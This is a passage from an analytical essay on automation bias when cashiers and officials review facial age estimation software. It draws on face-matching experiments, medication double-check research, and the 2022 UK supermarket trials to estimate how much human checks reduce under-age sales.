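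The labels in those experiments were wrong far more often than good software would be. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used a more realistic aid in five experiments with British volunteers. They based the aid's answers on a real algorithm's similarity scores but reversed a few, mostly on the pairs of photographs that were hardest for the algorithm. Each participant judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84, and those in the aided groups saw the aid's answers during the second set. In the first experiment the aid was right on 97.6 percent of pairs, and participants knew this. On the pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by an average of 5 points when the photographs showed the same person and 15 points when they showed different people, though these averages rest on only four pairs.

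By the formula above, some of this may have been reasonable, since an aid with that record deserves a lot of trust on a hard pair. The last experiment gives clearer evidence of bias. The aid was right 90.5 percent of the time, but for one group its errors fell on the easiest pairs, which at least 89 percent of people get right on their own. A person who is 95 percent reliable on such a pair should trust their own judgment over the aid's, because when the two disagree the person is about twice as likely to be right. Accuracy on these pairs still dropped, though by less than on hard pairs. This is automation bias in the strict sense, similar to a cashier serving someone who is obviously a child because the machine approved the sale.

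Impostors are rarer in practice than in these tests, where half the pairs showed different people. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cut that share to 10 percent. Participants judged each of 160 pairs twice, first alone and then with the answer of a face recognition system that was always right. Some saw a similarity score and others only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved equally, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", even in the judgements they made before seeing the system's answer. This shift was already present in the first quarter of the trials.

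The machine may not have caused that shift, because a further group of 111 people who had heard nothing about a computer leaned towards "match" to a similar degree. Seeing one match after another may be enough to make people lean that way. The similarity score seems to have counteracted this by showing people which answers were close calls. Carragher and Hancock had found no benefit from a score, but their participants could answer only "same" or "different", so their experiment could not have detected a change in confidence.

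The most recent experiment in this line, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer of a system that was right on 92.3 percent of pairs, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 79 percent. Time pressure made them rely more on the system, as they changed their answers on 17.7 percent of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8 percent after ten seconds.

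It is unclear whether time pressure also made participants accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs that the system got wrong, the number of right answers fell by 44 percent after a two-second look, 45 percent after five seconds and 31 percent after ten. The differences between the three speeds weren't statistically significant, but each participant saw only two such pairs at each speed, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. In an earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, time pressure had no significant effect on how much the aid helped.

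Hua and colleagues also recorded how sure people were of their first answer. Those who had guessed switched to the system's answer on 30 percent of the pairs it got right and 33 percent of the pairs it got wrong. Those who had answered "definitely" switched on 6.7 percent in both cases. These are shares of all pairs, including those where the person and the system had agreed from the start. People switched more often when they were less sure of their first answer, and they showed little ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

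### Ignoring good advice

If participants in the face experiments had followed every verdict, they would have done as well as the machine. They did worse because they also rejected correct answers. Researchers use the term "disuse" for failing to use a reliable aid. A related term is "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

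The table shows average accuracy in Carragher and Hancock's aided groups.

| The aid | Aid alone | People before | People with the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate, and people knew how accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accurate, but people did not know how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
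| Errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Poor, and people knew how poor | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor, but people did not know how poor | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Participants with the very accurate aid and no score were wrong on 16.5 percent of pairs, although the aid was wrong on only 2.4 percent. Even if they accepted all its errors, they must have rejected its correct answer on at least 14 percent of pairs. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared the same results with statistical models of how a person might combine an aid's answer with their own. According to Mueller and colleagues, the participants' performance matched some of the least efficient models. In Mueller and colleagues' own experiments, nobody scored 100 percent, although the computer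 was never wrong and participants had heard that it was more than 99.9 percent accurate on earlier tests.

The poor aid was barely better than a coin toss, but it did not lower people's accuracy, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. They apparently noticed that its answers often clashed with what they saw. This counts against any claim that people accept whatever answer a screen shows them. But a cashier can't count on noticing a bad age check in the same way, because even a bad one gives the right answer for nearly all the adults she serves.

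Attitudes towards machines may explain some of the variation. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) gave 160 people an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Those with more trust in automation relative to their self-confidence gained more from it. The researchers also looked again at 101 participants from the earlier experiments. The half who would choose a computer as their next partner had improved by 12.9 points, and the half who would choose a person had improved by 5.6. Participants gave this preference after the task, so their experience with the aid may have shaped it. Mueller and colleagues found no link between trust in AI and the gain from an aid, so the question remains open. Either way, a shop that picked its most trusting staff for age checks might get cashiers who accept the device's errors as readily as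 its correct answers.

At a till, ignoring good advice can do as much damage as accepting bad advice. A cashier who ignores the software's warning that a customer looks underage may sell alcohol to a child it had correctly flagged, whereas asking for ID after the software has cleared a customer delays the sale by only a few seconds.

The challenge age gives the cashier reasons to disregard the device. With the same 1,000 customers, 50 of them aged 17, a device using one of the best algorithms in NIST's August 2025 tests and a challenge age of 25 would show about 182 red lights, about 133 of them for adults. A cashier who obeyed would ask for ID and find that the customer was old enough nearly three times out of four. She might well conclude that red lights are mostly false alarms and go back to her own judgement, even though the software had worked as intended.

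### From the laboratory to the till

No participant in these experiments had to judge someone's age while seeing a machine's estimate, or decide whether to ask for proof. Applying the results to age checks is therefore an inference, and it is safer for some conditions than others.

Training rarely carries over well to face matching. Most participants in the face experiments were members of the public with no professional experience, but Mueller and colleagues cite research in which supermarket cashiers and passport officers matched faces no better than untrained people. Long practice at a till probably doesn't make cashiers much better at matching faces, partly because they seldom find out when they were wrong.

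False passes are much rarer in a shop than the machine's errors were in most of the face experiments. Among the 1,000 customers, about one green light in 860 would be a false pass with the algorithm just mentioned, and about one in 260 with Yoti's entry in the same tests. Carragher and Hancock's best aid was wrong on one pair in 42. People tend to be worse at spotting a problem when it is rare. In earlier research that Mueller and colleagues describe, people working without an aid missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. A cashier who meets a false pass once every few days has even less reason to expect one, so the laboratory figures probably understate the problem in this respect.

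The time pressure in the experiments applies partly to shops. A queue hurries the cashier, but the customer's face doesn't disappear after two seconds, so she can look again. A queue matters mainly because asking for ID makes everyone behind wait while the customer searches for a card, and the experiments included no such delay to others.

Judging age is different from judging identity, and it isn't obvious whether the difference makes a cashier better or worse at catching the software's errors. She can draw on a customer's voice, clothes and companions, which the software doesn't use and which nobody could see in cropped photographs, and that ought to help her. But she may be fooled by the same faces. People typically overestimate the age of someone who is smiling, and age estimation software has similar but stronger biases, according to *Biases in human perception of facial age are present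 and more exaggerated*. A smiling 17-year-old could seem older to the cashier and also be rated older by the software. The formula for weighing her judgement against the software's assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, so her agreement with a green light is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Participants in the online experiments also had less at stake, since they received a few pounds whatever they answered. A cashier who sells alcohol to a child may lose her job. That risk could make her more careful, but it could also make her follow the device more closely so that she can cite its verdict if the sale is questioned. *Check the box!* reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy can reduce the bias in flight simulations. A shop gets that benefit only if its staff believe they will be held responsible for a sale the device approved.

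The second premise, that people accept the verdict without checking it, is true by design where the till completes a sale on its own, but too strong where a device only advises. In the face experiments, people gave the machine's answer some weight, more when they were unsure, and they could rarely tell which of its answers were wrong. It is still unknown how often a green light would lead a cashier to stop asking for ID.

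A retailer could use test purchases to measure how the device affects cashiers' checks. Testers aged 18 or 19 who look younger would try to buy wine at tills where the device is switched off, shows green or shows red, and would note whether the cashier asks for proof of age. Because the testers are adults, no sale would be illegal. Comparing how often cashiers ask when the device shows green and when it is off would show how much it discourages them from asking. The purchases made on red would show how often they ignore it.

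## What makes a human check independent

If a cashier looks at a customer only after the light has turned green, her look may do no more than confirm the machine's answer. A human check on an age estimate is independent if it meets three conditions:

- The person uses evidence other than the machine's output, such as the date of birth on a card.
- The person reaches a judgement that the machine's answer hasn't led.
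- The judgement can change the outcome, so a cashier with doubts can actually stop the sale.

Many hospitals apply the same idea to medicines by having a second nurse check a dose before the patient gets it. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the original order, without cues from the first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a review of the research, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. Most of the others were "primed", meaning that the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

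*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, shows how a rule requiring a second check can produce checks that aren't independent. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. They were short of staff and time, and some thought a second check unnecessary for familiar drugs and patients, so they satisfied the rule with primed checks that the researchers call "performative at best". One nurse reasoned that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no need to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts.

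Even a second nurse reduces medication errors only modestly. A classic comparison cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is a 29 percent reduction, but the researchers who made the comparison doubted that it mattered clinically. Nurses also have a written order to check the dose against, while a cashier looking at a face has nothing comparable unless she asks for an ID card.

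### Who reviews a cleared customer

Most self-checkouts with an age check, like the MHouse tills that Biometric Update describes, involve an employee only when the software estimates that the customer is below the challenge age. The employee makes an independent check when she asks for an ID card, because she has the power to decide the sale and the date of birth is new evidence that shows whether the customer is old enough, whatever the software estimated.

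But this review can correct only needless challenges, because an under-age customer whom the software clears never reaches the employee. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, one of the best algorithms would hold about 182, including 133 adults. An employee who deals with that many holds may well feel that she checks the machine all day, even though she reviews only the customers it holds.

A short formula shows how much the staff can contribute. Suppose that the software clears a share $m$ of under-age customers. Staff accept a share $d$ of those clearances without looking, and when they do look, they miss a share $h$. The final false-pass rate is then

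$$m\,[\,d+(1-d)\,h\,]$$

The first term in the brackets covers the under-age customers whom no person checks, and the second covers those whom a person checks but misjudges. The table gives the result for software that clears 1 percent of under-age customers.

| Share of clearances accepted without looking | Staff who look miss 25% | Staff who look miss 50% | Staff who look miss 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
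| 0% | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| 50% | 0.63% | 0.75% | 0.95% |
| 90% | 0.93% | 0.95% | 0.99% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If staff look at every cleared customer and miss half of the under-age ones, they cut the rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. If they instead accept nine clearances in ten without looking, the rate is 0.95 percent, so they catch only one false pass in twenty. At an ordinary self-checkout, the share of clearances accepted without looking ($d$) is 100 percent by design, so the rate stays at 1 percent however observant the staff are.

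Staff catch a share $(1-d)(1-h)$ of false passes, where $d$ is the share of cleared customers they don't look at and $h$ is the share of false passes they miss when they do look. Because the two factors multiply, improving staff's judgement helps little if they rarely look. With $d$ at 90 percent, training that cut $h$ from 50 to 25 percent would lower the false-pass rate only from 0.95 to 0.93 percent. Getting staff to look at half of the cleared customers would lower it to 0.75 percent, with no improvement in their judgement.

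The formula treats all under-age customers alike. But a cashier is more likely to look up when the customer is obviously a child, so $d$ is probably lower for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old.

### Why staff who look still miss

In the formula, $h$ is the share of under-age customers that staff miss among those the software has already cleared. Most of the under-age customers the software clears look older than they are, so testing how many staff miss without the device would give too low an estimate of $h$.

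Suppose 1,000 customers are aged 17, and 100 of them look old for their age. The software clears 9 of those 100 and only 1 of the other 900, so $m$ is 1 percent. Staff working alone would miss 70 percent of the old-looking group and 20 percent of the rest, or 25 percent overall. But they would miss an average of 6.5 of the ten customers the software clears, so $h$ is 65 percent. The final false-pass rate would be 0.65 percent, more than two and a half times the 0.25 percent the retailer would have calculated from the test.

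These numbers are invented, but staff will miss more of the underage customers cleared by the software whenever the same faces mislead both, as smiling faces tend to. Staff share fewer of the software's mistakes when they use clues it doesn't, such as a customer's voice, and far fewer when they ask for an ID card.

Checking a card can also fail, because the customer may present someone else's. *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, counts such a card as fake even if it is genuine, which would cover a 17-year-old with an older sister's driving licence. People find these mismatches difficult to spot, especially when they are rare, as the face-matching research showed. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs. Mueller and colleagues add, from research on visual search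 and monitoring, that people miss rare targets more often over time.

False passes are also rare, at about one green light in 860 with the best algorithm in the earlier example. Suppose that a cashier suspected half of the under-age customers who get a green light and, wrongly, 2 percent of the adults who get one. She would then suspect about 34 adults for every child. If she asked all of them for a card, she would learn that her doubts about a green light were almost always unfounded, and she might stop acting on them. Nobody would tell her about the children she had missed.

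### Borderline cases

If a cashier decides before she sees the device's result, the device can't have influenced her decision, but she may still change it afterwards. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people gave their own answer first, then switched to the system's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. To keep the benefit of deciding first, the till would have to record the cashier's first decision and require a card if either she had doubts or the device flagged the customer. The cashier would then have checked every cleared customer herself, so $d$ would be zero and the final rate would be $m$ times $h$. The drawback would be more needless challenges, because the cashier's mistaken doubts would add to the device's false alarms.

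A manager who overrides a hold certainly has the power to change the outcome. But nothing in MHouse's arrangement ensures that the manager has any evidence beyond a look at the customer. Overrides of this kind can correct a needless challenge, but they can't catch a false pass, and they can create new illegal sales. If managers wrongly release a share $o$ of the under-age customers whom the software has held, and nobody checks the ones it clears, the total rate is

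$$m+(1-m)\,o$$

If the machine wrongly passes 1 percent of under-age customers ($m$ = 1 percent) and managers wrongly release one in a hundred of those it holds, the share who get through nearly doubles, to 1.99 percent. A shop should therefore record each override and ask the manager what they saw. An override is an independent check if the manager made it because they saw a driving licence rather than because they wanted to shorten the queue.

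An online reviewer who sees only the rejected selfie and its score is much like a second nurse who is told the first nurse's answer before checking it. Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a judgement would stop the machine's answer from influencing that judgement, but the service would still have to ask for new evidence, such as a document.

The UK Home Office's plans for asylum seekers raise the same question of order, with much more at stake. POST reports that the Home Office intends to test facial age estimation in 2026 and may use it from 2027 to advise officials who decide whether an unaccompanied person is a child. JURIST's *Rights group warns against UK facial age estimation plans for asylum process* reports that officials currently treat someone as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and behaviour clearly show them to be well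 over 18. If both officers saw an estimate of 24 before the interview, one software error could mislead them both, making the second officer a much weaker safeguard. They could avoid this by recording their conclusions before seeing the estimate. Officers refer people they haven't judged to be adults to a local authority for a fuller assessment, so a child whom both officers take for an adult misses that referral. Officials already make such mistakes without the software. Of the people they first judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17 percent later turned out to be children. Human Rights Watch and more than 60 other groups have urged the Home Office to abandon the plan.

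### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tried several ways of getting people to scrutinise a machine's answers, mostly in tasks that have little to do with shops. One is to make people think before they can follow a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call this "cognitive forcing" and tested three designs. In the first, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

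The 199 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three out of four meals. For comparison, some participants received its suggestion immediately with an explanation, and others worked without the AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

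| | Right answers, all meals | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced by a quarter the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people followed. But people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than they would have without it. Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing as without, presumably because participants also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. Those mistakes matter less at a till, where rejecting a correct green light only means asking an adult for ID.

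The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than a delay or a button. Participants also tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they followed fewer of its mistakes. A shop that installed a forced delay might therefore get complaints from cashiers as well as from waiting customers.

Training has had some success, according to *Automation*, the report on flight simulations. One of its studies tested 144 students, alone or in pairs, with a computer that gave six wrong instructions and failed to flag six problems. The students knew that the computer was imperfect and that their other instruments were always right. Those with ordinary training, who had learned that they could check the computer's instructions, followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students who were told that they must check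 every instruction followed 3.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who had also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them did best, but still followed 2.59, or 43 percent.

Showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second person. The co-pilots in this study had to solve multiplication problems while they watched the instruments, much as an employee might mind six self-checkouts while restocking a shelf.

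None of these measures reduced omission errors. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged problems, regardless of their training or whether they had a partner. This result applies most directly to self-checkouts, where a false pass is a problem the machine hasn't flagged. Training may help more when a cashier has to act on a green light herself.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. It reduced automation bias in the flight simulation mentioned earlier (Skitka and colleagues, 2000). In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. However, when Mosier and colleagues made professional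 pilots accountable, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check their instruments more, but conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking.

*Check the box!* explains that sharing a task with a machine can weaken a person's sense of responsibility, just as sharing it with a colleague can. In the flight simulations, students who believed the computer had taken over responsibility for a task made more omission and commission errors. A manager who wants cashiers to question green lights would therefore have to tell them that they are still responsible for the sale, which would bring back some of the worry that ITL promises its device will remove.

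Planted test cases can partly make up for the rarity of false passes. A young-looking adult tester buys wine while the device shows green, then tells the cashier whether she should have asked for a card. This gives her feedback that she would never get from a real false pass. But testers can't make false passes common enough to keep her alert. Raising them from one green light in 860 to one in ten would take about 94 testers for every 860 cleared customers, and even at that rate people miss nearly half of mismatched faces. An online service could add test photographs to a reviewer's queue far more cheaply.

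A till could also call an employee for a random sample of the customers it clears. If the alert looked the same as an ordinary hold, the employee wouldn't know whether the software had cleared the customer, and she would ask for a card either way. This would meet all three conditions for an independent check. Sampling one cleared customer in twenty would prevent only about 5 percent of false passes, no more than staff who accept nine clearances in ten and miss half of the false passes among the rest. The sample would mainly be useful for measuring how well the software works, because it would give the retailer the true ages of some of the customers cleared. With the algorithm in the earlier example, it would turn up one false pass for every 17,200 or so customers the software cleared, so a chain could learn something by pooling results from its shops, but a single grocer would wait a long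 time.

### Can a weak check do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that a human check can make matters worse if it catches few errors. Green examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He finds that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from an algorithm's advice, but typically for the worse, by detaining defendants it had recommended for release.

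Green objects mainly to the effects of trusting human oversight that doesn't work. This trust gives officials a false sense of security, so they adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. It also moves the blame for errors from those who chose the system to frontline staff, who have little power over it. He argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people must frequently override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

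His examples come from government, though he notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. A grocer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a grocer sets the challenge age at 23 instead of 25 because staff are always around to spot a child. In the worked example with an average error of 2.5 years, the software's false-pass rate for 17-year-olds would rise from 0.5 to 2.8 percent. If staff accept 90 percent of clearances without looking and miss half of the rest, their checks would lower the rate only to about 2.7 percent. The shop would sell to more than five times as many 17-year-olds as it would with the higher challenge age and no human check.

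Human oversight sometimes works. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, but he also cites research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The two findings are compatible, since staff who have information about a family that isn't in the algorithm's data are better able to catch its errors than experts who look at the same data.

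Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. In an age check, the cashier can look up the customer's date of birth without knowing how the software works or when to distrust it. Green's objection is therefore strong against relying on a cashier to notice by eye that the software has wrongly passed someone, but much weaker against a rule that makes her ask for an ID card.

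He would still allow human oversight, but an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve the case. Public approval suits a government better than a corner shop, but a retailer could still demand the evidence. Before counting its staff as a safeguard, it would need to know what share of the customers cleared by the software they look at and how many under-age customers they miss. Test purchases could supply both figures. Without them, the retailer should choose its software and its challenge age as if no one were checking the software's decisions.

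## When deferring to the machine is the better choice

The premise that deference makes outcomes worse assumes that there was a good human check to lose. Retailers and suppliers doubt that there was.

Yoti's *Exploring how facial age estimation improves the self-checkout experience* (2023) makes the fullest case for deferring to the machine. It argues that software, unlike a cashier, doesn't get tired on a long shift, do favours for friends or fear a customer's reaction. Yoti cites an estimate that age-restricted sales trigger more than one in five violent attacks on shop workers, so a cashier who is unsure about a customer's age has a good reason not to ask. A till that stops every such sale to a customer who looks under 25 makes that decision for her. Biometric Update's *Alcohol retailers awaiting digital age checks lay out what they want* (2026) reports that retailers on a panel that year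 expect digital proof of age to lead to fewer arguments, because a computer would be refusing the customer.

If cashiers don't always act when they think a customer is underage, a machine that estimates age from faces no better than they do could still protect children better, because it would act on its estimate every time.

### How well people judge age

Willner and Rowe (2001), in *Alcohol Servers' Estimates of Young People's Ages*, tested 100 people who sold alcohol in Welsh supermarkets, off-licences, corner shops and pubs. The servers looked at 80 photographs of people aged 13, 16, 20 and 22, for about five seconds each, and gave every face an age between 10 and 25. They put the 16-year-old boys at 18 or over in 38 percent of their estimates, and the 16-year-old girls in 56 percent. They also put the 13-year-old girls at 18 or over in 18 percent of estimates, and the 13-year-old boys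 in 3 percent. Older servers made larger errors.

On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, software with an average error of 2.5 years would put about 26 percent of customers who have just turned 16 at 18 or over. The servers did worse, although in a shop they would also have had voices and clothes to go on. But 18 is the wrong threshold for judging either the software or the servers, because British shops use Challenge 25. The servers' scale stopped at 25, so their answers don't show how many of these teenagers they would have placed safely above that age.

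In a larger test, Clifford, Watson and White (*Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation*, 2018) showed nearly 4,000 Australian passport photographs to 81 people, whose age estimates were wrong by about eight years. This figure is a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. If the errors follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is between six and seven years. The faces ranged from 7 to 70, and people were generally more accurate with the younger ones. They tended to judge young faces too old, as software does. They also shifted each estimate towards the age of the previous face, by up to 3.3 years when the two faces were about 31 years apart. A cashier who has just served a man of 48 might therefore see a 17-year-old as 20. The shift was smaller when nothing hid the face, so it is probably less than three years at a till. Software that scores each picture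 separately doesn't have this problem.

People also differ a lot in how well they judge age. In *Your ID, please?*, a study of how make-up and face masks affect judgements of young women's ages, some participants came within a year of the true age and others overestimated by up to 20 years. Participants over 34 had an average error of 4.4 years, compared with 1.8 for younger ones. A manager can't easily tell how accurate a particular cashier is.

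Two studies have tested how accurately people and software estimate age from the same faces. The first, *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, compared 30 Israeli students with 21 programs available between 2020 and 2022. The programs were less accurate overall, but for adults under 40 the result depended heavily on whether the person pictured was smiling.

| Average error, faces aged 20 to 40 | Students | 21 programs |
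| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, neutral | 4.5 years | 4.6 years |
| Women, smiling | 5.0 years | 6.9 years |
| Men, neutral | 4.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Men, smiling | 5.3 years | 5.9 years |

Individual programs varied widely around these averages. Across all these young faces, FaceX was wrong by 2.8 years on average and Face++ by 9.0, so a shop could have bought a program that was much better or much worse than a student at judging age.

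That comparison is out of date. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026), in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, compared ten newer open-source models with the same students' answers. The models did better on faces of people in their twenties and in most later decades, and the students did better only on faces of people over 70. But the study's main measure is how widely the estimates for a face scatter around their own average. This deliberately leaves out bias, which a shop can't ignore, because software that judged every teenager to be exactly eight years too old would score perfectly. Seven of the ten models still beat the students on ordinary average error, which includes bias, for neutral faces aged 20 to 39, where the students' error was 4.4 years. Both studies used only faces of white people aged 20 or over.

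If people's age estimates are off by 4.4 years on average, the same bell-curve calculation suggests they would judge about 7.5 percent of customers who have just turned 17 to be 25 or over. In NIST's tests, the rates for 17-year-olds ran from 1.9 percent with the best algorithm to 52 percent with the worst. The figure for people is rough, and probably too low, because the calculation leaves out that people tend to judge young faces too old. Still, a person who reliably asked for proof of age from everyone she took to be under 25 might do about as well as a middling algorithm. Any large advantage for the software would have to come from making those checks more reliably than people do.

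### How often staff don't ask

The 13- and 16-year-olds in Willner and Rowe's photographs had earlier tried to buy alcohol in real shops and pubs. When Willner and Rowe compared the completed sales with servers' estimates of the teenagers' ages, misjudged age seemed to explain only about half of the sales. In the other half, the seller presumably knew the customer looked too young, or hadn't looked. A till that holds the sale deals with both, even if the software is no better than people at judging faces.

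The most recent British figures come from Serve Legal, which makes more than 250,000 undercover compliance visits a year. Its chief executive, Kate Rand, writes in *Digital ID* that nearly one in four sales of age-restricted products failed a Challenge 25 check in 2024–25. In December, when shops have longer queues and newer staff, compliance falls by 15 to 18 percent in some sectors. Serve Legal sells these visits to retailers, and Rand doesn't explain how it chose the shops. A failed check means that staff didn't ask for ID when they should have, not necessarily that they sold to a child.

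Official tests in Upper Austria measure sales to minors more directly. Each year the regional government's testers, who are about 15, try to buy products reserved for adults, such as spirits. According to Krone's *Junge Testkäufer waren so erfolglos wie noch nie* (2026), they succeeded in 17.4 percent of 1,055 attempts in 2025. The testers usually avoid the busiest hours, so the rate may be higher at times such as Saturday afternoon.

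In 91 of the 184 successful purchases, the seller had checked the teenager's ID or age and sold the product anyway. Facial age estimation alone would not have prevented those sales, because it would have held the purchase and called an employee, who would have looked at the ID and made the same mistake. The officials in charge want software that calculates the customer's age from their date of birth, which is much simpler than facial age estimation.

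The Austrian rate was 31 percent in 2014, and officials credit the fall to the test purchases. There is no control group to confirm this, but Rand also reports lower failure rates among clients who audit regularly and use the results in training. A retailer deciding whether to buy cameras should therefore compare them with staff who are tested regularly, as well as with staff as they are now.

### The 2022 supermarket trial

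Four British supermarket chains tested Yoti's age estimation software on customers in the first half of 2022, under a Home Office scheme and with regulators' agreement. Asda, Co-op and Morrisons used it at self-checkouts, and Tesco used it at grocery collection lockers in a Tiverton car park. If the software didn't clear a customer, an employee checked their age, though customers in the shops could use Yoti's digital proof of age instead. Anyone could refuse the camera and ask for an employee.

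The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group, to which the four chains belong, reported that about 99,800 people used the technology, or 46 percent of those who bought age-restricted products other than tobacco at the self-checkouts and lockers. The retailers identified no under-age sales among them. Two retailers also sent in testers aged 18 and 19. The system rejected all 20 at a challenge age of 28 and all 30 at a challenge age of 30. The group concluded that the technology was more accurate and consistent than people at deciding who needed a Challenge 25 check.

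The government's account is much more cautious. The Home Office's *Key learning from the trial* (2022) covers these four trials and five others, and its *Details of the trials* (2022) describes how each worked.

| | Retailers' account | Government's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Better than staff | The trials "did not assess accuracy" |
| Challenge age | Between 25 and 30 | 25 at all four chains |
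| Light | Sunlight and shop lighting caused failed scans | Bright light could affect reliability |
| Interruptions | Two retailers paused for five weeks over a settings fault | No mention |
| Customers left out | Anyone 1.5 metres tall or shorter, including wheelchair users | No mention |

AVPA, the suppliers' trade body, nevertheless called the trials a "comprehensive success" and digital checks "more accurate than human estimates". Its statement linked to the government document that says accuracy was outside the trials' scope. The retailers had an interest in the result too. Computer Weekly's *UK government completes trials of age estimation technology* reports that Yoti and all four supermarkets belong to the British Retail Consortium, which used the trials to call for a change in the law.

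The 50 test purchases are the best evidence in the retailers' account, but there are few of them. If the system really passes a share $p$ of such testers, the chance of seeing no pass in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With no failures in 20 tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 14 percent. With none in 30, it is about 10 percent. A system that wrongly passed one tester in twenty would have a 36 percent chance of a perfect score in 20 tests and a 21 percent chance in 30. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 tests without a failure.

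The tests are small, but they are some evidence that the machines do better than the staff in the Serve Legal figure. Staff who failed to ask one customer in four for ID would have had about a 0.3 percent chance of asking 20 testers in a row. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a machine set to 28 or 30 has more room for error than staff who apply a limit of 25. A retailer could give its staff a similar margin by telling them to ask everyone who looks under 30.

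All the testers were old enough to buy alcohol, so nobody measured how often the system passes a child. Their age made the test harder, since a 19-year-old usually looks older than a 16-year-old, but it was easier in that they apparently weren't trying to get past the camera. A 17-year-old trying to buy alcohol might wear glasses, or choose a shop where a friend had got past the check.

The retailers' finding of "no underage sales identified" is weaker evidence than it sounds. When the software cleared a customer, it deleted the photograph and nobody asked for proof of age, so an under-age sale would normally have left no trace. If 500 of the 99,800 users had been 17 and the software had wrongly cleared 1 percent of them, there would have been five illegal sales, and the retailers would probably have reported the same result.

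There may not have been many 17-year-olds among the users in the first place. About 117,000 customers chose a staff check instead, and the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group thinks it reasonable to assume that people who looked too young avoided the camera. This matters beyond the trial. If a share $u$ of under-age customers use the camera, the camera clears a share $m$ of them, and staff serve a share $s$ of the others, then the share who get served is

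$$u\,m+(1-u)\,s$$

If $m$ is 1 percent and $s$ is 25 percent, a shop where 46 percent of under-age customers used the camera would serve 14 percent of all under-age customers. If only 10 percent used it, the shop would serve nearly 23 percent, close to the 25 percent it would serve without a camera.

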